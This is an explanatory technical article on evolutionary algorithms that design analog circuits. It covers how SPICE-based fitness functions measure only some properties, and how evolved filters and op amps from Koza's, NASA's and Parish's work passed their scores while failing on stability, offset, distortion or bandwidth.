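# Evolved Analog Circuits That Pass Their Fitness Tests and Fail on Unmeasured Behavior

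## What a circuit simulator measures and what each analysis leaves out

An analog circuit, such as an amplifier, filter or oscillator, has voltages that vary continuously, whereas a digital circuit uses two voltage levels to represent 0 and 1. Designing an analog circuit means choosing its topology (its components and how they connect) and its sizing (the value or dimensions of each component). Engineers do much of this work by hand, but since the mid-1990s researchers have also used evolutionary algorithms. These programs keep a population of candidate designs, score each one, and make the next generation from the better ones, with random changes.

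A fitness function turns a candidate circuit's measured behavior into a single score. The measurements usually come from a circuit simulator, though some projects take them from a chip whose transistors software can reconnect. Most fitness functions have used one kind of measurement, and every kind inherently leaves something out. The winning circuits were often poor in some respect that the measurement did not cover, such as stability, distortion or behavior at another temperature.

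### From a random circuit to a score

In *The Design of Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming*, Koza, Bennett and colleagues set out to evolve a low-pass filter, a circuit that passes low-frequency signals and blocks high-frequency ones. The filter had to pass everything below 1,000 hertz (cycles per second) and suppress everything above 2,000 hertz, using only inductors and capacitors.

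A candidate in their system is a small program, a tree of instructions for building a circuit. The instructions act on an embryo, which consists of a signal source, a source resistor, a load resistor and one or more plain wires that the program may modify. One instruction turns a wire into a capacitor of a certain value, another splits it into two parallel branches, and another adds a connection to ground. When the program has finished, the software writes the resulting circuit as a netlist, a text file with one line per component. According to the manual for ngspice, a free and widely used simulator, a line such as "R1 2 3 1k" puts a 1,000-ohm resistor between connection points 2 and 3.

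The netlist goes to SPICE, the standard family of circuit simulation programs. For the filter, SPICE computed the output voltage at 101 frequencies from 1 to 100,000 hertz. The ideal was 1 volt at the frequencies to be passed and 0 volts at those to be blocked. The fitness function added up the errors:

F = Σ wᵢ · |Vᵢ − targetᵢ|

The weight wᵢ was 1 for an error within the tolerance (30 millivolts in the pass band and 1 millivolt in the stop band) and 10 for a larger error. Errors at five frequencies between the two bands did not count toward the total. A lower total was better, and a circuit that SPICE could not solve received a penalty of 100 million.

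Programs with good scores become parents. Crossover swaps branches between two parents' trees, and mutation replaces a branch with a random new one. The system then builds a netlist for each offspring, simulates it and scores it, and the process repeats. Koza and colleagues ran this process on populations of 640,000 candidates spread over 64 processors. In generation 32 of one run, a filter met the requirement at all 101 points. Its layout was a ladder of inductors and capacitors that engineers had known for decades, though the group had not programmed in any filter theory.

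Researchers still use this loop. *SpiceMixer* (Uhlich, Bonetti and colleagues, 2025) drops the tree and applies crossover and mutation directly to the lines of the netlist. *SPECS* (Gençer, Uhlich and colleagues, 2026) starts from single-component circuits and lets them grow, using up to three million simulations per run. Its circuits have to compute a mathematical function, such as the cube root of the input voltage. The score sums the errors at 21 input voltages, again weighting small errors by 1 and large ones by 10. All 50 cube-root runs produced a circuit within tolerance at all 21 points, compared with 22 percent for the best earlier method. The search is now far more reliable, but the form of the score has barely changed since the 1990s.

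Parish (2010), in *Behavioural Synthesis of Analogue Integrated Circuits*, uses the term "shape fitting" for this form of scoring, which adds up the differences between the candidate's curve and a target curve. Two circuits that agree at the test points therefore receive the same score, however much they differ elsewhere.

### What each analysis computes

A SPICE program offers several separate analyses, and whoever writes the fitness function chooses which to use. Parish thinks that sweeps over constant voltages and sweeps over frequency are probably the most common choices in evolutionary work, and that simulation through time is less likely to be useful.

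Every analysis begins with the operating point, the steady voltages and currents in the circuit when its input carries no signal. To find it, the simulator treats every capacitor as a gap and every inductor as a piece of wire. It then refines a guess at the voltages until two successive guesses nearly agree; by default, ngspice accepts a difference of 0.1 percent or one microvolt, whichever is larger. The resulting voltages balance all the equations, but the balance may be unstable, like that of a pencil standing on its tip. The calculation does not check whether the circuit would return to its operating point after a small disturbance or run away from it.

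A DC sweep is a series of operating-point analyses with one parameter changed each time, here the constant input (Fischer, *CCS*, Heidelberg lecture slides). It shows how much the circuit amplifies a steady voltage and whether the output changes linearly with the input. It also gives the offset, the constant output voltage that an amplifier delivers when its input is zero (some papers call this bias). The sweep leaves out time, so a circuit that settles in a microsecond produces the same sweep as one that needs an hour or one that would never settle.

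AC analysis includes capacitors and inductors again. The program finds the operating point, replaces each transistor with a linear approximation that holds for tiny changes around that point, and computes how the resulting linear circuit responds to a sine wave at each frequency. It reports the output wave's amplitude and its phase, the angle by which it leads or lags the input, where a full cycle is 360 degrees. Engineers usually give the gain, the ratio of output to input, in decibels, which are 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. A gain of 1 is 0 decibels, a gain of 1,000 is 60 decibels, and a drop to about 0.71 is −3 decibels. An evolved amplifier described in the next section has a gain of 96 decibels, so its output is about 63,000 times its input.

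The linear approximation also limits the method. In a linear circuit, doubling the input doubles the output however large the input is, so the results cannot show how the real circuit handles large signals. They are also valid only around one operating point. All About Circuits' *AC Analysis in SPICE*, a page from the textbook *Designing Analog Chips*, warns that the real response, especially its phase, may differ because a real signal shifts the voltages around which the program made its approximation.

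Phase matters most in circuits with feedback, where part of the output returns to the input to correct errors. Every amplifier delays its signal a little, and at some frequency the delay amounts to half a cycle. At that frequency the correction arrives inverted and reinforces the error. If the signal is still as large after one trip around the loop, the circuit oscillates on its own. The usual measure of safety from oscillation is the phase margin, which is the number of degrees left before the lag reaches 180, measured at the frequency where the loop gain has fallen to 1. Analog Devices' *Thinking intuitively about op amp stability part 2 of 7* gives an example with a lag of 135 degrees, which leaves a comfortable margin of 45. Larger feedback resistors increase the lag to 175 degrees and leave a margin of 5, which the company's engineer calls unstable. In a linear analysis any positive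 margin is still stable, but at 5 degrees the circuit rings for a long time after every disturbance. A textbook amplifier shown on All About Circuits is far from stable without its stabilizing capacitor. It still has about 42 decibels of loop gain at the frequency where the lag reaches 180 degrees, so a disturbance at that frequency returns in phase and about 126 times larger.

Transient analysis drops the approximation and computes the full nonlinear circuit's voltages step by step through time. It can show clipping, slow settling and oscillation, but only for the chosen input and time span. It can also miss oscillation because the run starts from the operating point, where everything balances. Electrical noise would tip a real circuit off balance at once, but the simulation contains none, so the voltages may stay where they are, as All About Circuits' *Simulation of Oscillators* notes.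 According to EasyEDA's *Initial conditions and starting up circuits*, rounding errors eventually start most simulated oscillators, though this can take a very long time.

The simulated waveform can also be wrong. One standard method of stepping through time can add ringing that the circuit does not have, and too coarse a step can skip a short pulse. SPICE prints no warning in either case. An engineer who looked at the curve would become suspicious, but an evolutionary run simulates many thousands of candidates with nobody checking the curves, and Parish concludes that the run has to treat every simulation as correct.

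A transient analysis can unintentionally amount to a DC sweep. Gençer and colleagues take their 21 points from a single slow ramp that lasts 0.2 seconds. They build their circuits from resistors and SPICE's default transistor models. Parish notes that most of SPICE's default semiconductor models have their internal capacitances set to zero. If that is true of these transistors, the simulated output at each instant depends only on the input at that instant. The simulation then could not show a speed limit or an oscillation caused by delay even if a physical copy had one, though nobody has reported either in a physical copy.

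Noise analysis uses the same linear circuit as AC analysis, but the program switches the signal off and adds up, at the output, the small random voltages that resistors and transistors generate. The result at each frequency is in nanovolts per square root of hertz. In an example from All About Circuits, the curve sits at about 12 nanovolts per square root of hertz between 100 and 1,000 hertz, and multiplying by the square root of the 900-hertz bandwidth gives about 360 nanovolts of noise. Because the circuit is linear, noise analysis also misses large-signal behavior. The calculated noise can't start the circuit either, because the program only totals it at the output and never uses it to move any voltage away from the operating point.

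Temperature is a setting that applies to all the analyses. In ngspice it is 27 °C unless the user changes it, and the manual advises a separate netlist for each additional temperature. A constant-voltage sweep can also step the temperature directly. According to the standard equations, the current in a silicon transistor with a fixed 0.65 volts between its base and emitter terminals roughly doubles between 27 and 37 °C. Good designs make such changes cancel, but a fitness function based only on simulations at 27 °C does not reward this.

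Every analysis places the candidate circuit in a test fixture, which is the set of fixed sources, loads and probes around it, and different properties need different fixtures. *Optimization of Analog Circuits and Systems*, a book chapter on an evolutionary sizing program called GENOM, lists more than a dozen properties that a full test of an operational amplifier covers, including gain, phase margin, offset, noise, output range, power consumption, the speed at which the output can change, and the rejection of disturbances from the power supply. The chapter's own experiments used fixtures for four of them: gain, the frequency at which the gain falls to 1, phase margin and power.

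### Two filters with one gain curve

The gap between a good score and a good circuit can be total, and a pair of low-pass filters shows it in a few lines of algebra:

H₁(s) = ω₀² / (s² + (ω₀/Q)s + ω₀²)

H₂(s) = ω₀² / (s² − (ω₀/Q)s + ω₀²)

Each formula gives the ratio of output to input. The constant ω₀ is 2π times the cutoff frequency, where the filter changes from passing signals to blocking them, and Q sets how sharp that change is. The variable s is a complex number, equal to jω for a steady sine wave, where j is the square root of −1 and ω is 2π times the wave's frequency. AC analysis computes this case. The filters' formulas differ in the sign of one term.

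With s = jω the two denominators become

(ω₀² − ω²) + j(ω₀ω/Q)  and  (ω₀² − ω²) − j(ω₀ω/Q).

The size of a complex number a + jb is √(a² + b²), and the sign of b drops out when it is squared. Both filters therefore have the gain

|H| = ω₀² / √((ω₀² − ω²)² + (ω₀ω/Q)²)

at every frequency. Testing at a million frequencies instead of 101 would not separate them.

The phase does. The sign of b decides whether the angle of the complex number is positive or negative, so one filter's output lags the input by exactly as much as the other's leads it. For a cutoff of 1,000 hertz and Q = 0.707, a common choice because it makes the pass band as flat as possible, the values are:

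| Frequency | Gain of both filters | Phase of H₁ | Phase of H₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Hz | 0.0 dB | −8° | +8° |
| 1,000 Hz | −3.0 dB | −90° | +90° |
| 2,000 Hz | −12.3 dB | −137° | +137° |
| 10,000 Hz | −40.0 dB | −172° | +172° |

What the sign means physically comes out of the poles, the values of s that make the denominator zero. Each pole describes one of the circuit's natural motions, the way its voltages move by themselves after a disturbance. The real part of the pole is the rate at which the motion grows, or dies away if it is negative, and the imaginary part is its frequency. For H₁ the poles are

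s = −ω₀/(2Q) ± jω₀√(1 − 1/(4Q²)),

and for H₂ the first minus sign becomes a plus. With the numbers above, ω₀ is 6,283 per second and the real part is 4,443 per second, negative for H₁ and positive for H₂. In the first filter a disturbance fades as exp(−4443t). In the second it grows as exp(4443t) while it swings at about 707 hertz. Suppose it begins as one microvolt of noise. To reach 10 volts it must grow ten-million-fold, the natural logarithm of ten million is 16.1, and 16.1 divided by 4,443 per second is 3.6 milliseconds. In a physical circuit the supply voltage would halt the growth somewhere, and the output would keep oscillating or stick near a limit. In neither case would it be a filtered copy of the input.

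AC analysis still gives an ordinary gain curve for H₂. It computes the steady sine wave that would satisfy the equations, but the circuit would never settle into that wave.

A DC sweep doesn't distinguish the two formulas either, because both equal exactly 1 at s = 0, so the output matches the input. A transient analysis would expose the instability of H₂ as soon as a signal entered, because any signal excites the circuit's natural response. With no signal, the output could stay near zero for a while. A rounding error of 10⁻¹⁵ volts would take about 8 milliseconds to grow to 10 volts, so a 5-millisecond test would show no obvious problem.

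AC analysis in ngspice returns phase along with amplitude, so rejecting H₂ requires no extra simulation. A fitness function built on gain discards the phase, but adding one target (−90 degrees at the cutoff) would distinguish this pair. The program also has a pole-zero analysis that looks for the poles directly, although the manual warns that the numerical search can miss some in a large circuit or return too many.

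Nobody can build H₂ from ordinary resistors, capacitors and inductors alone, because a network of these parts has no internal energy source and so its disturbances cannot grow. The inductor-capacitor filter that Koza and colleagues evolved therefore could not have had this fault, although a circuit that did would have passed its fitness function. Circuits with transistors can have the fault, because transistors can feed energy from the power supply into the signal.

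### A thousand volts from a fifteen-volt supply

Distortion is the part of an output that is not a scaled copy of the input. Engineers usually measure it by feeding in a pure sine wave and looking for harmonics, which are extra waves at whole-number multiples of the input frequency. Total harmonic distortion is the combined strength of the harmonics as a percentage of the output's strength at the original frequency.

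Take an amplifier with a gain of 60 decibels, a factor of 1,000, that runs on supplies of plus and minus 15 volts. Users of AC analysis customarily enter an input of 1 volt so that the output equals the gain. The program multiplies by 1,000 and plots an output of 1,000 volts. The plot shows the correct gain, but the circuit could not produce that voltage, because an ordinary amplifier cannot deliver more than its supply. A sine wave with a peak of more than 15 millivolts already drives this one to its limit. With a peak of 1 volt, the output jumps between its two extremes in nearly a square wave, which has a total harmonic distortion of about 48 percent. AC analysis leaves out these harmonics because it computes only one output frequency for each input frequency.

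This can mislead working engineers. In *INA128*, a thread on Texas Instruments' support forum, Alberto ran an AC analysis of an amplifier chip with a gain of 10,000 and got an output of 10,000 volts. A transient analysis of the same design showed the output levelling off as it should. The reply attributed the discrepancy to a problem with the chip's model in AC analysis and said that the output should have stopped at the supply voltage. According to the textbook, AC analysis treats every signal as too small to disturb the circuit, so the result could occur even if the model had no fault.

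ngspice has a distortion analysis of its own, which computes the second and third harmonics, but for small inputs only. Clipping of the kind in this example takes a transient run with a signal of realistic size.

### How unmeasured behavior goes wrong

A property that the score leaves out can go wrong in three ways.

Often nothing selects for a behavior that the fitness test doesn't measure, so its value is arbitrary. H₁ and H₂ tie under a score based on gain, so the winner is whichever one the random changes happened to produce. A transistor circuit that nobody tested for stability may be perfectly stable, but its high score doesn't make that more likely.

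The problem is worse when an unmeasured property conflicts with one that the fitness function rewards. The textbook amplifier with 42 decibels of excess loop gain needs a capacitor to keep it from oscillating. The capacitor doesn't affect a DC sweep, so evolution may keep it or lose it. But if the fitness function also rewards amplification at high frequencies, which the capacitor reduces, or subtracts a small penalty for each component, dropping the capacitor raises a candidate's score. Selection then works against stability in each generation, and a longer or better search makes the loss of the capacitor more certain.

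Finally, a circuit can pass under the test conditions and fail under others. Gençer and colleagues score every candidate with the same 15-volt supplies and the same 1,000-ohm load. For an input of 0.25 volts, their squaring circuit must deliver 62.5 millivolts. A candidate could do that by pushing 62.5 microamperes through the load, whatever the load's resistance, and it would score perfectly. With a 10,000-ohm load, it would produce 625 millivolts, ten times too much. Gençer and colleagues report results for only the one load, so it is unknown whether any of their circuits works this way. Detecting a dependence on load, supply or temperature requires changing that condition and measuring again. GENOM does this at the corners, the extreme combinations of such conditions, which takes nine simulations for each candidate.

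## An amplifier evolved on a five-point DC sweep

An operational amplifier, or op amp, is a high-gain amplifier used as a building block, usually with feedback resistors around it. In 1996 and 1997 John Koza, Forrest Bennett, David Andre and Martin Keane evolved two of them with the method that had produced their low-pass filter, and scored both using only a DC sweep. The first was meant to have a gain of 1,000, or 60 decibels, and it did well in every test the group reported. The second reached a gain of 64,860, or 96 decibels, but its output sits at 7.44 volts when it should be at zero, it has 7 percent distortion, and its gain falls off above roughly 1,000 hertz.

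### Four penalties from five outputs

Each run started from an embryo with three wires that evolution could modify and several fixed resistors. One of these resistors connected the output back to the input. In an ideal inverting amplifier, which turns a positive input into a negative output, the size of the gain equals the feedback resistance divided by the source resistance, so the fixed resistors set a ceiling on the gain. For the second amplifier, the ceiling was 1,000,000, or 120 decibels.

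The population was again 640,000. SPICE swept each candidate through five input voltages, and the fitness function added up four penalties: one for missing gain, one for offset and two for nonlinearity. Lohn, Colombano and colleagues, in *Towards Evolving Electronic Circuits for Autonomous Space Applications*, adapted this kind of score at NASA's Ames Research Center and explain how to get each quantity from the five outputs. The gain G is the slope of the line between the first point and the last. The offset V₀ is the output at zero input. For the nonlinearity, the program computes the slope between the two leftmost points and the slope between the two rightmost, and compares each with G. With the Stanford group's weight of 0.1 on the offset, the total is

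F = (1,000,000 − G) + 0.1·|V₀| + |G_left − G| + |G_right − G|

and lower is better. The formula adds volts to plain ratios, so the relative importance of offset and gain depends on the size of the numbers that happen to come out.

None of the four terms involves time. The evolved circuits could include capacitors, but a capacitor's effect on a changing signal could not improve a circuit's fitness.

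The group could have used SPICE's other analyses, which are named in its patent, *Method and apparatus for automated design of complex structures using genetic programming*. But running a second analysis on every candidate would have added a lot of computing time, because 87 generations of 640,000 candidates come to about 56 million circuits, and the group's 64 processors ran at only 80 megahertz.

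### How the offset dropped out of the score

The best circuit appeared in generation 86. Koza, Andre and colleagues (1997), in *Design of a high-gain operational amplifier and other circuits*, give its total penalty as 938,427, which breaks down like this:

| Penalty | Calculation | Points | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing gain | 1,000,000 − 64,860 | 935,140 | 99.65% |
| Nonlinearity, both terms | what remains | about 3,286 | 0.35% |
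| Offset | 0.1 × 7.44 | 0.744 | 0.00008% |

In the fitness measure, ten volts of offset cancelled out one unit of gain, which at this level is about 0.0001 decibels. A candidate with a gain of 64,861 and an offset of 7.44 volts would have beaten an equally linear one with a gain of 64,860 and no offset. The program measured every candidate's offset, but offset could decide between two candidates only when they were practically tied on everything else.

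One reason to give offset little weight is that, as Lohn and colleagues point out, a single piece of wire scores very well on offset, linearity and power consumption, and fails only on gain. If those three properties count for too much early in a run, evolution may settle on the wire and have trouble leaving it, because the first few components that add gain will probably make everything else worse.

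Still, a small weight doesn't explain the result by itself, as the 60-decibel amplifier shows. Koza and colleagues report that the best version of that circuit appeared in generation 109, with a total penalty of 0.178 and an offset of 0.2 volts. If the weight was again 0.1, the offset contributed 0.02 points, or about 11 percent of the total. It could influence selection because the gain had practically reached its target of 1,000 and the gain penalty had nearly vanished. In the later run, the gain never came within 900,000 of the ceiling, so the gain penalty stayed enormous to the end and the other terms never had much influence on selection.

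Measuring the shortfall in decibels would have greatly changed the relative weights of the penalties. The generation-86 circuit is 23.8 decibels short of its ceiling, and its offset penalty of 0.744 is about 3 percent of that number. The two nonlinearity terms would also have needed rescaling. It is unclear whether evolution would then have found a better amplifier, because a different score would have changed the search from the first generation.

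### A sweep range that does not fit the gain

The stated sweep range of −10 to +10 millivolts and the gain of 64,860 cannot both be right. At that gain, a 10-millivolt input would produce 649 volts, but a DC sweep, unlike AC analysis, keeps the output within the supply voltages. With supplies of plus and minus 15 volts, the output could change by at most 30 volts over the 20-millivolt range, so the slope across the sweep could be no more than 1,500, or 63.5 decibels.

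The mistake is more likely in the range than in the gain, because a separate time-domain test also gave a gain above 90 decibels. Perhaps "millivolts" should have been "microvolts". Lohn and colleagues plot the DC response of their own evolved amplifiers from −10 to +10 microvolts, and over that range the Stanford circuit's output would move only 0.65 volts either way. The sentence may also have come from the work on the 60-decibel amplifier, where an input of 10 millivolts gives a sensible 10 volts. The group's overview chapter doesn't settle the matter, as it mentions only "several different DC input voltages".

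The penalty arithmetic is the same in either unit, since it uses slopes and the output at zero, but the unit determines how much of the amplifier's output range the linearity penalties covered. If the sweep was in microvolts, the output moved through about 1.3 volts of a possible 30, and a circuit could score well on linearity while being very nonlinear over the rest of its range.

### What the later tests found

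Koza's group ran the missing tests on the finished circuit. The time-domain simulation gave a gain of 94.1 decibels and total harmonic distortion of 7.07 percent. The bandwidth, the frequency at which the gain has dropped by 3 decibels, was 1,078 hertz. The 60-decibel amplifier had a gain of 59.7 decibels, distortion of 0.17 percent and a bandwidth of 79,333 hertz. All of these figures come from simulation.

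The amplifier's 1,078-hertz bandwidth would explain the small loss of gain in the time domain if the group tested it with a 1,000-hertz sine wave, as it did the earlier amplifier. At that frequency, an amplifier with this bandwidth and a simple roll-off would lose 2.7 decibels, close to the reported loss of 2.1.

The second amplifier's bandwidth is too narrow even for telephone speech, which extends to about 3,400 hertz. This should not all be attributed to the fitness function, because amplifiers commonly trade bandwidth for gain. Engineers often compare designs by multiplying the two, and the product is nearly the same for both circuits, at 79 megahertz for the first and 70 megahertz for the second. The second circuit's narrow bandwidth may simply be the usual result of having 65 times the gain. The score did not reward designs that avoided this trade-off, but there was no companion run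 with a penalty for narrow bandwidth to show whether evolution could have found one.

Distortion is a more complicated case, because the two nonlinearity penalties do measure something related to it. Assume that the five inputs were evenly spaced and that the response curve bends steadily in one direction, like a shallow piece of a parabola:

V_out = V₀ + G·x + b·x²

where x is the input, running from −X to +X, and G and b here stand for sizes without regard to the inversion. The slopes of the two outer segments then differ from G by 1.5·b·X each, so the penalties add up to 3·b·X. Setting this equal to 3,286 gives b·X = 1,095, which is 1.7 percent of the gain. A sine wave that just fills the sweep would produce a second harmonic half that large, or about 0.8 percent.

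The time-domain test found more than eight times as much distortion. This kind of distortion grows in proportion to the signal, so a signal about eight times larger than the sweep would explain the increase with the same DC curve. If the sweep was in microvolts, that signal would swing the output by a bit over 5 volts, which is plausible. The distortion could also come from time-dependent effects, which a DC sweep doesn't measure. Either way, the fitness function tested linearity under easier conditions than the later test did.

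Feedback, which normally reduces distortion, could do very little here. Call the gain of the evolved circuit without feedback A. For an ideal inverting amplifier whose feedback resistor is a million times its source resistor, the gain with feedback is

G = 1,000,000 / (1 + 1,000,001/A)

For G to be 64,860, A has to be about 69,000. Dividing A by the resistor ratio gives a loop gain of about 0.07, so the feedback removes only about a fifteenth of the distortion. Someone using the circuit as an ordinary op amp would choose a much smaller resistor ratio, giving up most of the gain for lower distortion and wider bandwidth.

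Strong feedback may also make an amplifier oscillate, and the reported tests don't cover strong feedback. The time-domain run produced a measurable, amplified sine wave, so there is no sign that the circuit oscillates with the resistors it evolved with. Whether it would stay stable with a smaller resistor ratio is unknown.

### Two amplifiers and their titles

The group chose to run the later tests, and it published the bad numbers with the good ones. The claims in its papers also changed from one amplifier to the next. *Evolution of a Low-Distortion, Low-Bias 60 Decibel Op Amp* (Koza, Andre and colleagues, 1996) reported "good frequency generalization", and *Evolution of a 60 Decibel op amp using genetic programming* (Bennett, Koza and colleagues, 1996) repeated the phrase. The claim was fair, because a circuit selected only on constant voltages amplified well up to 79 kilohertz.

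The title of Koza, Bennett and colleagues (1997), *Evolution Using Genetic Programming of a Low-Distortion 96 Decibel Operational Amplifier*, no longer includes "low-bias", and the abstract no longer mentions frequency generalization. The title still includes "low-distortion", which is hard to defend for a circuit with 7.07 percent distortion when decent audio amplifiers stay below 0.1 percent.

As the abstracts claim, the second amplifier shows that genetic programming can evolve both the topology and the component values of such a circuit. But Koza, Andre and colleagues (1996), in *Design of a 96 Decibel operational amplifier and other problems*, also made it the main example of a broader idea, that with genetic programming "What You Want Is What You Get". On this view, the user only has to supply the parts and a fitness measure for "the major operating characteristics of an op amp". The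 measure used for this amplifier omitted bandwidth, which is surely one of those characteristics, and gave offset so little weight that it was nearly irrelevant.

### NASA's amplifiers

Lohn and colleagues evolved amplifiers with a different system. It described each circuit as a list of construction instructions, and it used 1,200 candidates over 5,000 generations, or six million simulations per run. They did ten runs with a gain ceiling of 120 decibels and ten with a ceiling of 100, and they report the best circuit from each set. The score for these runs summed the missing gain, the offset and the nonlinearity, in a manner similar to Stanford's. Both winners again had an offset of several volts:

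| Amplifier | Gain | Offset at output | Offset divided by gain | Bandwidth | Gain × bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 60 dB | 1,000 | 0.2 V | 200 µV | 79,333 Hz | 79 MHz |
| Stanford, 96 dB | 64,860 | 7.44 V | 115 µV | 1,078 Hz | 70 MHz |
| NASA, 75 dB | 5,324 | 3.64 V | 684 µV | 7,590 Hz | 40 MHz |
| NASA, 85 dB | 18,642 | 5.44 V | 292 µV | 282,800 Hz | 5,272 MHz |

The 96-decibel circuit has the worst output offset of the Stanford circuits, but the fourth column shows that it has the smallest input offset of the four. Input offset is the input voltage that would cancel the output offset, and engineers usually quote it because a high-gain amplifier magnifies any small internal imbalance along with the signal. Many ordinary op amp chips have an input offset of around a millivolt, nearly ten times that of the evolved circuit. The comparison favors the evolved circuit, though,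 because a real chip's offset comes largely from small differences between transistors that should be identical, and a standard simulation treats them as identical.

An output offset of 7.44 volts would still be a problem. On 15-volt supplies, the output could swing only about 7.5 volts in one direction but 22 in the other, so half of every large wave would clip early. A capacitor after the output would block the constant voltage but would not restore the lost swing. In NASA's 75-decibel amplifier, the offset drives 36.4 milliamperes through the load with no signal present.

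Neither group scored bandwidth, and the last column shows that the product of gain and bandwidth varies by a factor of 130 between the two NASA circuits alone. The faster circuit consumed 8.17 watts and the other 0.82, while a common op amp chip uses well under a tenth of a watt. Lohn and colleagues name power as one of the objectives in their amplifier work, but the sum they give for these two runs does not include it.

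A second series of experiments did include power in the fitness function, and it comes close to testing what better scaling would do. The targets were a gain of 60 decibels, an offset of at most 1 volt, power use of at most 1 watt and a limit on nonlinearity. The fitness function normalized each error before adding it and counted only shortfalls, so improving a property that already met its target did not improve the score. Over 25 runs with this fixed score, the best circuits had an average offset of 0.35 volts and used 0.69 watts, but their average gain was only 44.5 decibels, a factor of about 170.

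Offset and power improved, but gain fell. The lower gain explains part of the improvement in offset. Dividing the average offset by the average gain gives about 2 millivolts at the input, worse than any amplifier in the table. The populations were also half as large as before, and the gain target was different, so the two series are not a controlled comparison. Lohn and colleagues also tried making the targets harder during the run. When difficulty rose each time a circuit met the current targets, the average gain rose to 54.1 decibels, but offset and power also rose, to 1.23 volts and 1.96 watts. When a second population of targets evolved alongside the circuits, one run out of 25 met all four targets.

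Lohn and colleagues judged from their simulations that their evolved designs were "electrically well behaved" and fit to build. That is a generous description of an 8-watt amplifier with a 5-volt offset. Lohn's group was more cautious about matching human engineers, noting that practical amplifiers have to meet a dozen or so specifications and that the fitness function would need to account for each one. Koza, Jones and colleagues took this approach in *Toward Industrial-Strength Automated Design of Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming* (2004), where they scored an amplifier on sixteen measurements.

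## Filters and oscillators judged by gain curves, poles or equations

None of the amplifier experiments compared two kinds of measurement under otherwise equal conditions. Parish came closer in a University of Birmingham doctoral thesis, evolving one filter under two fitness functions with the same parts and population size. One function compared pole positions and the other compared gain curves. The two winning filters had nearly opposite faults.

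### One filter, two scores

The target was a fifth-order (five-pole) Chebyshev low-pass filter with a cutoff of 1,000 hertz. In a Chebyshev filter, allowing small ripples in the pass band makes the drop beyond the cutoff steeper. Engineers can look up a standard ladder of inductors and capacitors for this filter, so faults in an evolved version are easy to recognize. Each run evolved a population of 500 candidates for up to 1,000 generations. A candidate could contain up to 16 resistors, inductors and capacitors, and the embryo held only a signal source and a load resistor.

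For the pole score, the simulator located each candidate's poles and also its zeros, the values of s at which the output vanishes (the target has none). The score was

S = B·(Δpoles + Δzeros) + Σ k(dᵢ)·B/N

where Δpoles and Δzeros are the errors in the number of poles and zeros, dᵢ is the distance in the complex plane between a candidate's pole or zero and its counterpart in the target, N is the number of poles and zeros, and B is a constant. The factor k grows with distance but never reaches 1, so the whole sum stays below B. One missing pole therefore costs more than five badly placed ones, and evolution tends to get the number right before it adjusts the positions. A run ended when the score fell to 50.

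The gain score was calculated in the usual way, by measuring how closely the circuit's gain curve fit the target at 401 frequencies from 1 to 10,000 hertz. A run ended when the total error fell to 4.0 volts, an average of about 0.01 volts per frequency.

| Run | Pole score: generations | Pole score: best (goal 50) | Gain score: generations | Gain score: best (goal 4.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 47.49 | 1,000 | 4.94 |
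| 2 | 240 | 29.16 | 1,000 | 6.33 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 285.67 | 1,000 | 9.92 |
| 4 | 514 | 47.17 | 513 | 3.996 |
| 5 | 121 | 48.48 | 1,000 | 6.47 |

Four of the five runs scored on poles reached their goal, compared with one of the five scored on gain. The goals are in different units, so these counts don't show that poles are an easier target. The best filter from the pole runs had a gain curve of the right shape but lost far too much signal in its pass band. The best filter from the gain runs passed signals at about the right level, but its gain curve had too few ripples and fell off much too slowly above the cutoff, and its phase was wrong.

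### The level that the poles leave open

The formula for a filter with five poles and no zeros is

H(s) = K / ((s − p₁)(s − p₂)(s − p₃)(s − p₄)(s − p₅))

The pole score measures p₁ to p₅ but not K. On a decibel scale, changing K moves the whole curve up or down without changing its shape, which is the error Parish found.

The evolved circuit lost voltage at low frequencies because its input resistor was 20.75 kilohms, roughly ten times the target's. Only the resistors matter at low frequencies. They form a voltage divider, so when a large resistor sits in front of a small load, most of the voltage drops across the resistor.

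A single-pole filter can deliver much less voltage to its load without any change in its pole. One example has a source resistor R, a load of 1,000 ohms and a capacitor C across the load. With R at 1,000 ohms and C at 318 nanofarads, the pole lies at −6,283 per second and half the input voltage reaches the load. With R at 20,750 ohms and C at 167 nanofarads, the pole is in the same place and the circuit would get the same pole score, but the load receives only 4.6 percent of the input voltage, a loss of almost 27 decibels.

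Evolution made the same kind of adjustment in the five-pole filter. According to Parish, the inductor values were about a tenth of the target's, which kept the poles in place despite the large resistor. Parish calls the resulting attenuation "essentially random", because the score didn't measure it. In a sixth-order filter evolved with the same score, the attenuation happened to come fairly close to the target.

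A fourth-order filter from the same series had a gain above 0 decibels at some frequencies. Parish attributed this to a simulation error because the circuit had no amplifying parts, but the gain remained under stricter accuracy settings. It may have been real, because although a circuit without a power supply cannot put out more power than it takes in, resonance between an inductor and a capacitor can raise the output voltage above the input voltage. The stable second-order filter H₁ in the first section, for example, would peak at 6.3 decibels if its Q were 2. The score did not include K, so nothing kept the gain below 0 decibels.

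### Why the gain score missed the ripples

The gain score included the ripples and the steep drop but gave them little weight. The 401 frequencies were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so 201 of them were at or below 100 hertz, where the target curve is nearly flat. Half of the score therefore measured little besides the pass-band level, which the winner got right.

The ripples of a fifth-order Chebyshev filter get closer together near the cutoff. The ripples after the first dip lie between 309 and 1,000 hertz, a range that contains only 51 of the test frequencies. Even if the rest of the curve fitted perfectly, the goal of 4.0 would allow an average error of 0.078 volts at each of these points. A typical ripple of half a decibel on a 1-volt signal is 0.056 volts high, so a filter with no ripples could have met the goal.

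The slow drop above the cutoff has a similar explanation. The score measured errors in volts, and for a 1-volt input, a gain of −40 decibels gives 0.010 volts and −60 decibels gives 0.001. A filter that reaches −40 decibels instead of −60 therefore lets through ten times too much of an unwanted signal but is only 0.009 volts off, less than the average allowance. Koza's group had guarded against this by weighting large stop-band errors more heavily.

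The phase error is simpler, because the score did not use phase at all.

Pole positions and gain curves complement each other. If a candidate's poles and zeros all match the target's, its stability and the shape of its gain curve also match, and its phase can differ only by a full inversion. One gain measurement at a low frequency would then determine the magnitude of K, the gain constant. But Parish's program offered the two scores as alternatives, and the thesis contains no run that combined them.

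The pole score also had practical problems. In most runs that used it, SPICE failed on 10 to 20 percent of the candidates, compared with about 5 percent under the gain score. A programming error gave a few candidates enormous scores, which Parish noticed afterward and thought harmless. Most seriously, the simulator's pole-zero analysis often returned wrong results for circuits containing op-amps, so the score could reliably check for instability only in filters without amplifying parts, which cannot be unstable.

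### Active filters scored on gain alone

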